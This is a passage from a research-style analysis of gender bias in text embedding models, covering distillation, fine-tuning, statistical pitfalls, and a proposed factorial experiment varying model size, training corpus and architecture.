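A change in anisotropy alone could produce the whole drop. In the simplified picture used earlier, every vector has a shared part that makes up a fraction c of its squared length. If distillation cut c from 0.70 to 0.46 and left the text-specific parts unchanged, the average cosine would fall from 0.776 to about 0.60.

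Yadav's own check gives reason to suspect this. After mean-centring or removing the top components, the effect of distillation was unstable and sometimes reversed. Yadav accepts that the raw drop isn't conclusive by itself and relies on a second test, StereoSet, for support.

### How much StereoSet adds

In this test, Yadav measured how much closer a sentence's context lies to a stereotyped completion than to an anti-stereotyped one. A positive score indicates bias towards the stereotype, and an asterisk marks scores that differ significantly from zero.

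| | Professions | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base | +0.0018 | −0.0017 | +0.0094* |
| E5-base, binary classification | −0.0002 | +0.0142 | +0.0135 |
| E5-base, distillation | +0.0129* | +0.0132* | −0.0004 |

The professions column supports Yadav's conclusion, but the other two don't. On gender, binary classification raised the score slightly more than distillation did, although only the distilled model's score is significant. On race, distillation removed E5-base's preference for stereotypes.

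These scores come from 24 tests (six models in four categories), which Yadav didn't correct for multiple comparisons. About one of the 24 would be significant by chance. A strict correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.002. The distilled base model's professions score would still be significant (p = 0.0004), but the distilled large model's score of +0.0066 would not (p = 0.016). Yadav also tested each score against zero and not against E5-base's score, so the table doesn't establish that the fine-tuned models differ from their starting point.

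A wider range of cosines would also inflate these differences. Under the same simplification, the change in c would multiply them by 1.8, raising 0.0018 to about 0.003. That is still well below 0.0129, so distillation may have strengthened some stereotypes about professions. But these stereotypes are about what people in a job are like, and need not involve gender.

### Whether the two methods used the same data

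The difference could come from the method or from the fine-tuning data. Yadav doesn't name the data for either version, so we can't tell whether both learned from the same texts.

The choice of teacher is also puzzling, because the distilled version of E5-base started from the same model that served as its teacher. A student that starts as an exact copy already matches its teacher, so something else in the training must have moved its vectors. Yadav mentions MarginMSE as an example of a distillation loss. This loss compares only the difference between a relevant and an irrelevant document's scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. If Yadav used it, the general level of the cosines could have shifted, which would lower S without any change in gender bias.

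Yadav suggests that distillation preserves subtle gender information because the student copies the teacher's full output. That could explain why a student keeps its teacher's bias, but not why it would become more biased than its teacher.

The evidence that distillation can increase bias is better, though it comes from BERT and not from embedding models. In *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT three times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then distilled each fine-tuned model (the teacher) into students with 1 to 12 layers. Students with 6 to 12 layers were often more biased than their teachers, including on WEAT, whose effect size isn't sensitive to how high the cosines are overall. The 12-layer students were as large as their teachers, so smaller size can't fully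 explain the increase. But the students started from random weights, without BERT's pretraining, and the bias scores varied a lot between runs.

### Why 290 million pairs can mislead

Yadav's statistical correction is useful whatever caused the drop. The first version of the analysis pooled every pair of a man's and a woman's biography within an occupation, up to about 290 million pairs, and treated the pairs as independent. As a result, a difference of only 0.0046 between two models had a p-value of practically zero.

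The pairs aren't independent because the same people appear in many of them. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women there are a million pairs, and one unusual biography affects 1,000 of them. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations. The faulty test divides by √1,000,000 = 1,000, but dividing by about √1,000 ≈ 32 would be more realistic, so the test understates the uncertainty about thirtyfold.

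Yadav instead took one difference per occupation and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 28 differences by size and checks whether the rises and falls balance. To estimate the uncertainty within each occupation, Yadav repeatedly resampled people rather than pairs. Each resample is quick to compute because, for vectors of length 1, the average cosine over all pairs equals the dot product of the men's average vector and the women's average vector.

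Both distilled models reached the smallest p-value possible with 28 occupations, 2/2²⁸ or about 7 × 10⁻⁹, which occurs only when all 28 scores move in the same direction. But a change in the general level of the cosines would also move all the scores together, so the p-value alone doesn't show that gender bias changed. It also doesn't account for chance differences between fine-tuning runs, because Yadav tested only one model of each kind.

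### Fine-tuning on job data

*Unified Work Embeddings* tests associations between gender and occupations more directly. The researchers fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2, an open embedding model with 109 million parameters, to match skills with job titles and sentences from job advertisements. The job titles came partly from real US advertisements and partly from GPT-4o-mini, and the advertisement sentences were synthetic. The researchers then measured how strongly sentences about men and women were associated with engineering and arts job titles, and with career and family.

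| Effect size | Engineering and arts | Career and family |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| After fine-tuning, one vector per text | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Finished model | 1.57 | 0.39 |

The finished model compares texts token by token, so the middle row is the fairer comparison with the starting model. The association with job titles rose by 0.35, on a scale with a maximum of 2, while the more general association hardly changed. The overall level of the cosines can't explain this rise, but more uniform scores within each group could. The developers didn't test whether the increase was significant.

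In *ConFit v2*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an embedding model on real interview decisions to match CVs with vacancies. They varied whether the CVs included the applicant's gender and which hard negatives they used. Hard negatives are non-matching CVs that the model learns to push away from a vacancy. Here they were either rejected applicants or "runners-up", CVs that an earlier version of the model had placed in the top 3% to 4%. The table shows the share of men among the ten CVs ranked highest for each vacancy.

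| Hard negatives | Gender removed | Gender included |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Runners-up | 66.7% | 69.7% |

Including gender raised the men's share by 5.2 and 3.1 percentage points, although only about 15% of the CVs stated it. Yu and colleagues used runners-up to improve accuracy, but this also lowered the share by 3.8 and 5.9 points, about as much as including gender had raised it. They suggest that runners-up make the model rely on information other than gender.

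Men made up 72% of the candidates in the data, so only one of the four versions ranked them above their overall share. That share isn't a neutral benchmark for every vacancy, because the gender balance differs between industries. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, and differences of a few points could be partly due to chance.

### Moving one model from male to female

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the gender bias of GTE-base, an open embedding model with 109 million parameters. They measured the bias with questions whose answer could be a man or a woman, such as a request for a famous athlete. Their bias score is the share of questions for which the top document is about a woman minus the share for which it is about a man, so it runs from −1 (all men) to +1 (all women).

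The contrastive training used 172 questions, with documents about women as matches and documents about men as non-matches. Kim and colleagues made 60 versions by varying the learning rate, the length of training and how much of the model they changed. In some versions they trained only the last one to four linear layers, and in others they averaged the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

On a validation set with equal numbers of documents about men and women, the original model scored −0.52. If each top document was about either a man or a woman, 76% were about men and 24% about women. Fine-tuning moved the score as far as +1.00, where every top document was about a woman. Fine-tuning on a small amount of well-chosen data can therefore shift a model across most of the scale without changing its size or pretraining text.

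Moderate fine-tuning had little effect on search quality. Kim and colleagues measured this on seven search tasks using NDCG@1, which rates the top search result from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.526, and the fine-tuned versions that best offset the male lean of various chatbots scored between 0.519 and 0.528. Fine-tuning preserved search quality much better than projection, which stretches each query's vector along the direction of the word "female" and cut the score to between 0.38 and 0.42. These figures don't cover the most extreme versions, and accuracy on a separate question-answering test eventually fell with heavier fine-tuning.

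This experiment shows how far fine-tuning can move a model, but it does not show how far ordinary fine-tuning moves one. It measures a general lean towards men or women, similar to the common shift, rather than the spread across occupations. Still, companies rarely disclose their fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning alone could explain a large difference in lean between two commercial models.

### What fine-tuning could alter inside a model

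In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) looked for the parts of an embedding model that make its search scores depend on gender. They tested five models on 118 search queries, with documents in male, female and neutral versions. One query was about career opportunities for nurses, and its documents described nursing as a good choice for women, for men or for "you". The male versions tended to score higher than the female ones, and both tended to score lower than the neutral ones.

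To locate the cause, the researchers ran a model on two versions of a document, copied internal values from one run into the other and measured how much the score changed. The gender signal was already present in the input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before any processing. It then reached the final vector mainly through a few of the last layers' attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.

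Fine-tuning could therefore change the input embeddings or the way the late heads use them. Changing the late layers may be enough, since Kim and colleagues reversed GTE-base's lean even when they trained only the last few linear layers. Chen and colleagues could push the scores towards either male or female documents by adding a gender direction to the output of the late heads. Adding one to the input embeddings shrank the differences whichever direction they chose, which may just be the effect of noise.

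The late heads also help the model match words in the query with words in the document. Training that suppresses gender in these heads could harm search quality, although Kim and colleagues found little loss from moderate changes.

The location of these heads suggests that some of the pathway comes from pretraining. In three models based on DistilBERT, the strongest effects came from heads 3 and 11 of the last layer, even though the models differed in their search training or pooling. The same two heads stood out in the last layer of a BERT-based model. DistilBERT's developers copied its starting weights from BERT, so the heads may have had this role before any search training. *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?* (Rekabsaz and Schedl, 2020) also points to pretraining as a source. It found that neural search models were more biased towards men than keyword search was, and that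 this bias generally grew when the models started from pretrained embeddings.

But Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, found no fixed set of heads responsible for bias. Bias was spread evenly over the heads except for rare classes with a strong gender imbalance, and the heads involved in those cases changed when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning. The two studies used different tasks, so both results may hold. Chen and colleagues didn't test their models before search training, so it's unclear whether that training strengthened the gender signal or only carried it over from the base model.

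## An experiment that could separate data from architecture

No published experiment seems to vary model size, training text and architecture separately in finished text embedding models. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) shows why separating them matters, though it measured accuracy and not bias. The developers of ModernBERT, a recent encoder, had reported better results than the older DeBERTaV3 but hadn't released their training data, so either the design or the text could explain the gain. Antoun and colleagues trained a ModernBERT on the same French corpus as an existing DeBERTaV3 model. DeBERTaV3 scored higher on all five tasks, even though ModernBERT was trained on three passes through the corpus and DeBERTaV3 on only one.

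### Ninety training runs

A factorial experiment on bias could use these factors:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Size | 17 million, 150 million and 1 billion parameters |
| Corpus | Wikipedia, web text, and the same web text with gendered words swapped |
| Architecture | encoder and decoder |

That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations, or cells. With five seeds in each, researchers would train 90 models.

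The Ettin recipe by Weller and colleagues suits this design because the encoder and decoder of each size have the same number of layers, the same width and the same learning rate. They differ only in which words each can use as context and in what each learns to predict. These two differences always occur together, so the experiment would measure their combined effect.

For the third corpus, software would swap gendered pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father" in a random half of the documents. Each occupation would then appear about equally often near masculine and feminine words, although names and other clues to gender would remain. Swapping the words in every document would only reverse the stereotypes, so that "nurse" became associated with men. The two web corpora would differ only in their gendered words, whereas Wikipedia and web text differ in other ways too.

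### Equal tokens, equal compute

Each model has to be trained long enough for associations to form, and it is unclear whether the models in the twelve-model BERT experiment were. Yahia and colleagues report scores for OLMo 2 1B throughout its training. About 64% of the total rise in its overall CrowS-Pairs score had occurred by 21 billion tokens, and 90% by 84 billion. Training each model on 100 billion tokens therefore seems reasonable.

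English Wikipedia has only a few billion tokens, so training would have to repeat it many times. Researchers could keep this repetition from becoming a confound by cutting every corpus to 4 billion tokens and training on each one 25 times.

Models that see the same number of tokens don't use the same compute. The usual estimate, which Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, also use, is

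compute = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. At 100 billion tokens, the largest model uses 59 times as much compute as the smallest. Giving the smallest model equal compute would take 5.9 trillion tokens, or almost 1,500 passes through the corpus. It's cheaper to save copies of the large models during training. A 1-billion-parameter model has used as much compute after 15 billion tokens as a 150-million-parameter model has after 100 billion, so researchers can compare those two.

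Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, towards the end of training. A copy saved midway hasn't had that final stage, so it needs an adjustment before testing. Antoun and colleagues gave each of their saved copies some extra training with a falling learning rate.

Training both models on the same number of tokens also gives decoders more predictions to learn from. Decoders predict nearly every token, whereas Ettin's encoders predict only the hidden ones, about 30% of the total for most of their training. If decoders prove more biased, researchers should also compare decoders after 30 billion tokens with encoders after 100 billion, when both have made about the same number of predictions.

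The learning rate can change which corpus looks better. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of a web corpus, and a slight increase in the learning rate changed which version produced the more accurate model. Before computing any bias scores, researchers could avoid favouring one corpus by choosing the learning rate separately for each cell, based on how well the model predicts unseen text.

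Wang, Wu and colleagues recommend a very low learning rate for all datasets. At that rate, the ranking of 23 datasets by prediction error was almost the same for a 125-million-parameter model as for a tuned model with a billion parameters. Such a low rate probably wouldn't suit a study of bias, because the models learn so little that they may not form gender associations.

### The contrastive stage and two smaller arms

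Every model would then get the same contrastive training, with the same pairs, temperature and pooling rule. A final layer should reduce every output vector to 256 entries, because the embedding dimension would otherwise grow with model size, from 256 to 1,792 in Ettin's designs.

Takehi et al. (2025), in *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them*, used 172.8 million public training pairs released by the company Nomic. A random 20 million of these should be enough here. They also found that Ettin and ModernBERT models need a higher learning rate at this stage than older encoders, so researchers should choose the rate that gives the best search accuracy for each architecture.

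Testing each model's pronoun probabilities before contrastive training would help show which associations came from pretraining. Yahia and colleagues found that turning three base models into chat models changed their preference for gender stereotypes by only −0.4% to +8.1%. Contrastive training may have a larger effect, since it changes what the vectors represent.

One smaller arm would vary only the contrastive stage. Researchers would copy the five medium-sized encoders trained on ordinary web text and train the copies on either ordinary or gender-swapped pairs, with either the standard loss or distillation. Existing models can't replace this arm. *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* (2026) shows that three well-known open search models, Contriever, RetroMAE and E5, were each trained on different text, and that RetroMAE also has a different loss. Yadav compared two methods on one base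 model but didn't name the fine-tuning data.

The other arm would vary only the amount of text, as Wang and colleagues did with image-text models. Medium-sized encoders would train on 4, 20 or 100 billion unique tokens of web text. Each would process 100 billion tokens in total, making 25, 5 or 1 passes through its text. This arm would need ten extra runs, since the main design already includes the 4-billion-token runs.

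### Outcomes chosen in advance

Researchers should publish their list of outcomes before training starts:

- the common shift
- the spread across occupations
- the correlation with the share of women in each occupation
- the standardised spread, which is the spread divided by the standard deviation of cosines between unrelated words
- the number of places a CV moves in a search when someone swaps its gendered words

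The standardised spread should be the main outcome, because the embedding models' cosines will cover different ranges. The statistical model described below has seven effects, so testing five outcomes would mean 35 tests. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 83%.

Researchers should also measure each model's ordinary search accuracy, since a model that has learned little may look unbiased. The documents used to measure accuracy should come from none of the training corpora, because a test built on Wikipedia pages, for example, would favour the models trained on Wikipedia.

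The experiment also needs a rule for failed runs. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs of small Pythia models and identifies two outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, whose training error spiked. In Yahia and colleagues' results, these two seeds have the lowest overall CrowS-Pairs scores of the ten at that size. Keeping failed runs could therefore make a cell look less biased, but removing them after seeing the bias scores would allow cherry-picking. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) excludes Pythia runs using a fixed limit on prediction error, and a similar limit would work here.

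### Dividing up the variance

The score of one model can be written as

yᵢⱼₖₗ = μ + Nᵢ + Dⱼ + Aₖ + (ND)ᵢⱼ + (NA)ᵢₖ + (DA)ⱼₖ + (NDA)ᵢⱼₖ + εᵢⱼₖₗ

Here μ is the average over all 90 models. Nᵢ, Dⱼ and Aₖ are the main effects of size, corpus and architecture, each averaged over the other two. The terms in brackets are interactions. For example, (ND)ᵢⱼ is the effect of combining a particular size and corpus, beyond their separate effects. The last term, ε, is the variation between seeds in the same cell.

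To get the share of variance due to the corpus, researchers first compute its sum of squares,

SS(corpus) = 30 × Σⱼ (average score on corpus j − overall average)²

where 30 is the number of models trained on each corpus. They then divide by the total sum of squares, which adds up the squared distance of all 90 scores from the overall average. Because every cell has five runs, the sums of squares for all the effects and for the seeds add up exactly to the total. Released models don't form such a balanced set, so their shares overlap.

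The following numbers are invented. They show the average standardised spread when architecture has no effect and the standard deviation between seeds is 0.03:

| | Wikipedia | Web | Swapped web | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Large | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The corpus accounts for 75% of the variance (sum of squares 0.80), size for 6% (0.07), their interaction for 12% (0.13) and the seeds for 7% (0.07).

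The 6% understates the effect of size on Wikipedia, where the spread doubles from the smallest to the largest model and size accounts for 89% of the variance. On either web corpus, size accounts for none of the variance. When an interaction is this large, researchers should report the effect of size for each corpus separately.

The shares also depend on which corpora the researchers choose. Without the swapped corpus, the share due to the corpus falls from 75% to zero, because Wikipedia and web text have the same average. Size and the interaction then account for 40% each. No developer is known to sell a model trained on swapped text, so the shares without that corpus are more relevant to differences between deployed models. The swapped corpus is still useful for showing how much of the bias comes from gendered words.

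### How small a difference the experiment could detect

The smallest difference that researchers can reliably detect between two groups of n runs is roughly

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With σ = 0.03:

| Comparison | Runs in each group | Smallest reliable difference |
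|---|---|---|
| Two single models | 1 | 0.12 |
| Two cells | 5 | 0.05 |
| Two corpora or two sizes, averaged over everything else | 30 | 0.02 |
| Encoders and decoders | 45 | 0.02 |
| The effect of size on two corpora | 10 in each of four groups | 0.05 |

The interaction, in the last row, compares the gap between small and large models on one corpus with the same gap on another, so it combines the noise of four averages. In the invented example the two gaps differ by 0.20, which would be easy to detect. An interaction of 0.03 would probably go undetected even with 90 runs.

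The standard deviation of 0.03 is an assumption, and doubling it would double every limit in the table. A pilot with five seeds would help only a little, because if it gave 0.03, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.09. The limits also differ between outcomes. If the correlation with employment varied between seeds by 0.11, as it did in the MultiBERTs, the limit would be about 0.2 for two cells and 0.08 for two corpora.

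The contrastive arm needs fewer runs because each pretrained model appears in all four versions, so differences between the pretrained models largely cancel. If the scores of two versions correlated at 0.7 across the five models, the limit would fall from 0.05 to about 0.03.

This calculation treats the list of occupations as fixed. The Multi-Bootstrap, a method from Sellam and colleagues, also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test items. It repeatedly draws random sets of seeds and test items, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result each time, so the variation in the results reflects uncertainty from both.

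### What each result would mean

| Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| Similar change with size on Wikipedia and web text, in both architectures | model size |
| Wikipedia and web models differ by a similar amount at every size | composition of the text |
| Size matters on one corpus but not another, or changes direction | size and text together |
| Encoders and decoders differ in every combination | architecture or pretraining task |
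| Scores change between 4 and 100 billion different tokens | amount of text |
| Contrastive versions differ more than the pretraining corpora do | later training |
| Seeds differ as much as cells do | chance |

Bias should fall on the swapped corpus whatever the model's size, so a fall wouldn't decide between these explanations. If bias didn't fall, that would suggest the models pick up gender from names and other clues, or that the score measures something other than gender.

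### Cost and cheaper versions

Antoun and colleagues used 1,300 H100 GPU-hours to train a base-sized ModernBERT, with roughly 150 million parameters, on a trillion tokens. Training a medium-sized model on 100 billion tokens would therefore take about 130 hours. If training time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a small model would take 15 hours and a large one 870. The 90 runs would take about 30,000 hours, or roughly 33,000 with the contrastive training and smaller arms. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is about $100,000, not counting failed runs or learning-rate searches.

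The large models account for 86% of the pretraining cost. Training the small and medium ones first would take about 4,300 hours and cost about $13,000. Seed studies of bigger models cost far more. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues estimated that 25 seeds for their Pythia models would cost about $10 million.

Several groups have already published models that cover some of the conditions this experiment needs. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses some of the larger ones to study how skills develop during training.

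| Models | What varies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ettin (2025) | size from 17 million to 1 billion, encoder or decoder | a second corpus, repeated seeds |
| DataDecide (2025) | 25 corpora, 14 sizes up to 1 billion, 3 seeds | encoders, equal tokens across sizes |
| PolyPythias (2025) | seeds, at several sizes up to 410 million | a second corpus, encoders |
| OLMo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters | controlled changes of corpus, repeated seeds |
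| LLM360's Amber and Crystal | mainly text or mainly code, both with 7 billion parameters | other sizes, repeated seeds |

OLMo 3, a newer model with 7 billion parameters, could show whether a result from OLMo 2 holds for the next generation.

DataDecide offers the best cheap way to test the effect of the training text. Magnusson and colleagues trained three full runs on each of the 25 corpora at the largest size, so researchers could turn these 75 models into embedding models without doing any pretraining. By the estimates above, the contrastive stage would take about 2,600 hours and cost about $8,000.

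The size comparison is harder because each DataDecide model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. A model with 150 million parameters was trained on 15 billion tokens and one with a billion parameters on 100 billion, so the larger models also had more text. Researchers could match the amount of text by using copies of the larger models saved at 15 billion tokens. Most of the smaller models also have only one complete run, because Magnusson and colleagues stopped the runs with second and third seeds after a quarter of the largest model's compute budget or less.

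The Ettin models vary in both size and architecture. Their developers saved a copy of each model every 8.5 billion tokens and published the training text in the order it was used, so researchers can compare all sizes at the same point in training. Combining Ettin with DataDecide wouldn't show whether the effect of the corpus depends on the architecture, because every DataDecide model is a decoder. Neither Ettin nor DataDecide includes a gender-swapped corpus.

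### From small models to large ones

The corpus that works best for a small model is often, but not always, the best one for a larger model. In DataDecide, the ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus at a billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is for ten question-answering tests, and nobody seems to have computed a similar one for gender bias.

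Bias may be harder to predict. Magnusson and colleagues found that predictions work better when scores vary little between runs on the same corpus and widely between corpora. On gender tests, the variation between seeds is fairly large compared with the variation between corpora. They also found that the probabilities small models assign to answers predict at least as well as counts of correct answers. This is a reason to prefer gender gap scores to tests such as CrowS-Pairs, which only count how often a model prefers the stereotype.

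If the effect of the training corpus depends on model size, results from small models can be misleading about large ones. In the invented example, training on web text produces more bias than training on Wikipedia in small models, but less in large ones. A developer who chose Wikipedia based on tests of small models would end up with the more biased large model.

Researchers could test this by publishing a prediction for the large models after training only the small and medium ones. Even a correct prediction would cover only models of up to a billion parameters, and some embedding models have 8 billion or more. One training run with 7 billion parameters would take about 6,000 hours, so training models of that size on two of the corpora, with three seeds each, would take more compute than the whole original experiment.

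### What outsiders can learn about closed models

A company's small and large embedding models offer a natural comparison, but only if the company confirms that both had the same training text and recipe. Even then, if σ is 0.03, the two models would have to differ in bias by about 0.12 for a reliable result. Pairs from several companies would be more informative, but at least six independent pairs would all have to differ in the same direction, since five would do so by chance 6% of the time.

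If a service lets customers shorten the output vectors, an outsider can isolate the effect of embedding dimension. Comparing an old model with its successor reveals much less, because the company has usually changed many things at once.

Companies could help by publishing statistics about their training text rather than the text itself. Google reports that EmbeddingGemma, an open model, was trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens in total, including 314 billion in a first round of embedding training and 20 billion in a second. These figures don't show how the text portrays women and men. For each of the 58 occupations in the nine-model comparison, a company could publish how often the occupation appears near feminine words and how often near masculine words. These 116 numbers per training stage would reveal little about the text itself. Researchers could then check whether models trained on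 more stereotyped text are also more biased, although model size and training recipe would still differ between companies.

The companies could run the strongest tests. Wang, Wu and colleagues write that data teams at leading AI companies routinely train small models to compare datasets. An embedding team that keeps such models could score each for gender bias by embedding about 70 short texts, then publish the results without releasing any weights. To prevent selective reporting, the company could agree in advance with an outside auditor on the models, the word list and the outcome measures. The results would show what changes bias within that company's training recipe. Explaining why its model differs from a competitor's would also require one of the two companies to train its model on the other's data.
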